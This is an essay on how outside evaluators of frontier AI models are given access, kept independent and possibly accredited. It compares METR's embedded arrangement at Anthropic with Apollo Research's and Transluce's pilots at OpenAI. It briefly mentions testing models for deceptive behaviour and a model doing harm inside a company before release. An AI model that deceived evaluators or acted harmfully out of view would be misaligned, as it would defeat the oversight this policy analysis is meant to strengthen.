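Self-assessment is easier to defend when standards are good. A small company that follows a precise test method can get a reliable result without paying for a certifier, and an authority can repeat the test later. If standards are vague or missing, an honest vendor may make a mistake that an experienced assessor would have caught.

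### Evaluators inside the AI companies

There is no accreditation scheme for the organisations that assess the most capable models. One of them, METR, wrote in a post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything". Its role has since grown considerably, but AI companies still decide which assessors get access and on what terms.

These terms affect how competent an evaluator can be in practice. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that experts who see only the finished model, shortly before release, will miss important risks. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and its safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour and would itself benefit from more access, but the argument is sound.

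Access was much narrower at the start of 2026. To review Anthropic's February report, METR used a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the report that included five passages redacted from the public one, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In a separate pilot with several companies, any participant could withdraw without METR disclosing it publicly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

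In October, Anthropic let six METR employees work in its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two of OpenAI's assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
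|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people; no end date announced | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, and selected evaluations and records |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
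| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR has the broadest access of the three. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily.

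Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review that METR published on 5 November, and it had redacted most of the key evidence in METR's October assessment. When a report lacks its main evidence, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and accreditation would normally give them grounds for that trust.

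All three evaluators may tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full report. Under an unusual restriction, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. This protects against misunderstandings, but it could keep a whistleblower's remark out of the report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal.

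Assessors also vary in their independence. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, apart from computing, equipment and office space. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers so that they can improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier could not give a client such advice and then certify the result. Goodfire's contribution may therefore be very useful without being an independent assessment.

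A public authority could do some of this work without an invitation. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to the most capable general-purpose models. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit sent teams of six, as METR and Apollo Research do, covering six companies at once would take its entire staff.

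### Should evaluators need a licence?

Some proposals would have governments choose the evaluators. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield suggested in 2019 that governments should license private regulators for AI, set the outcomes they must achieve, and require developers to buy the services of one. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. Both proposals would stop developers from hiring an unqualified evaluator, but developers could still choose the most lenient licensed one unless the government checked the evaluators' verdicts.

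A less formal approach is to standardise the conditions under which evaluators work. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a private standard for this, AEF-1, and Transluce will use it to describe its conditions at OpenAI. Readers could then compare two evaluators' access and independence without interpreting two different contracts, but the comparison would not show whether either evaluator was good at finding misalignment.

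One objection to licensing or accrediting evaluators is that it certifies little until evaluation methods have settled. An accreditation body can check whether a laboratory measures lead correctly by sending it a sample with a known lead content, but it has no AI model with a known probability of causing a catastrophe. It could check only that evaluators followed their own procedures, and two accredited evaluators could follow different procedures and reach opposite verdicts. The public might still take "accredited" to mean that someone had verified the evaluators' conclusions. Early accreditation could also favour the few organisations whose current methods became the criteria.

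The objection is strong for verdicts on misalignment but weaker for other parts of the work. An accreditation body could already check whether an evaluator has financial ties to the developer, keeps records that another team can follow, protects confidential information and employs people with relevant experience. ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, may be a better starting point than the one for laboratories, because inspectors in other fields also have to rely on professional judgement. The body could add repeatable tests to the scope of accreditation one at a time. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has stressed that such tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

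The scope of any accreditation would have to be narrow and public. An evaluator might be accredited to run a specified hacking test on a fixed network, but not to conclude that a model is safe to release. Its reports could mark which findings fell within the accredited scope and which rested on its own judgement, as accredited laboratories already do when they add opinions to test results.
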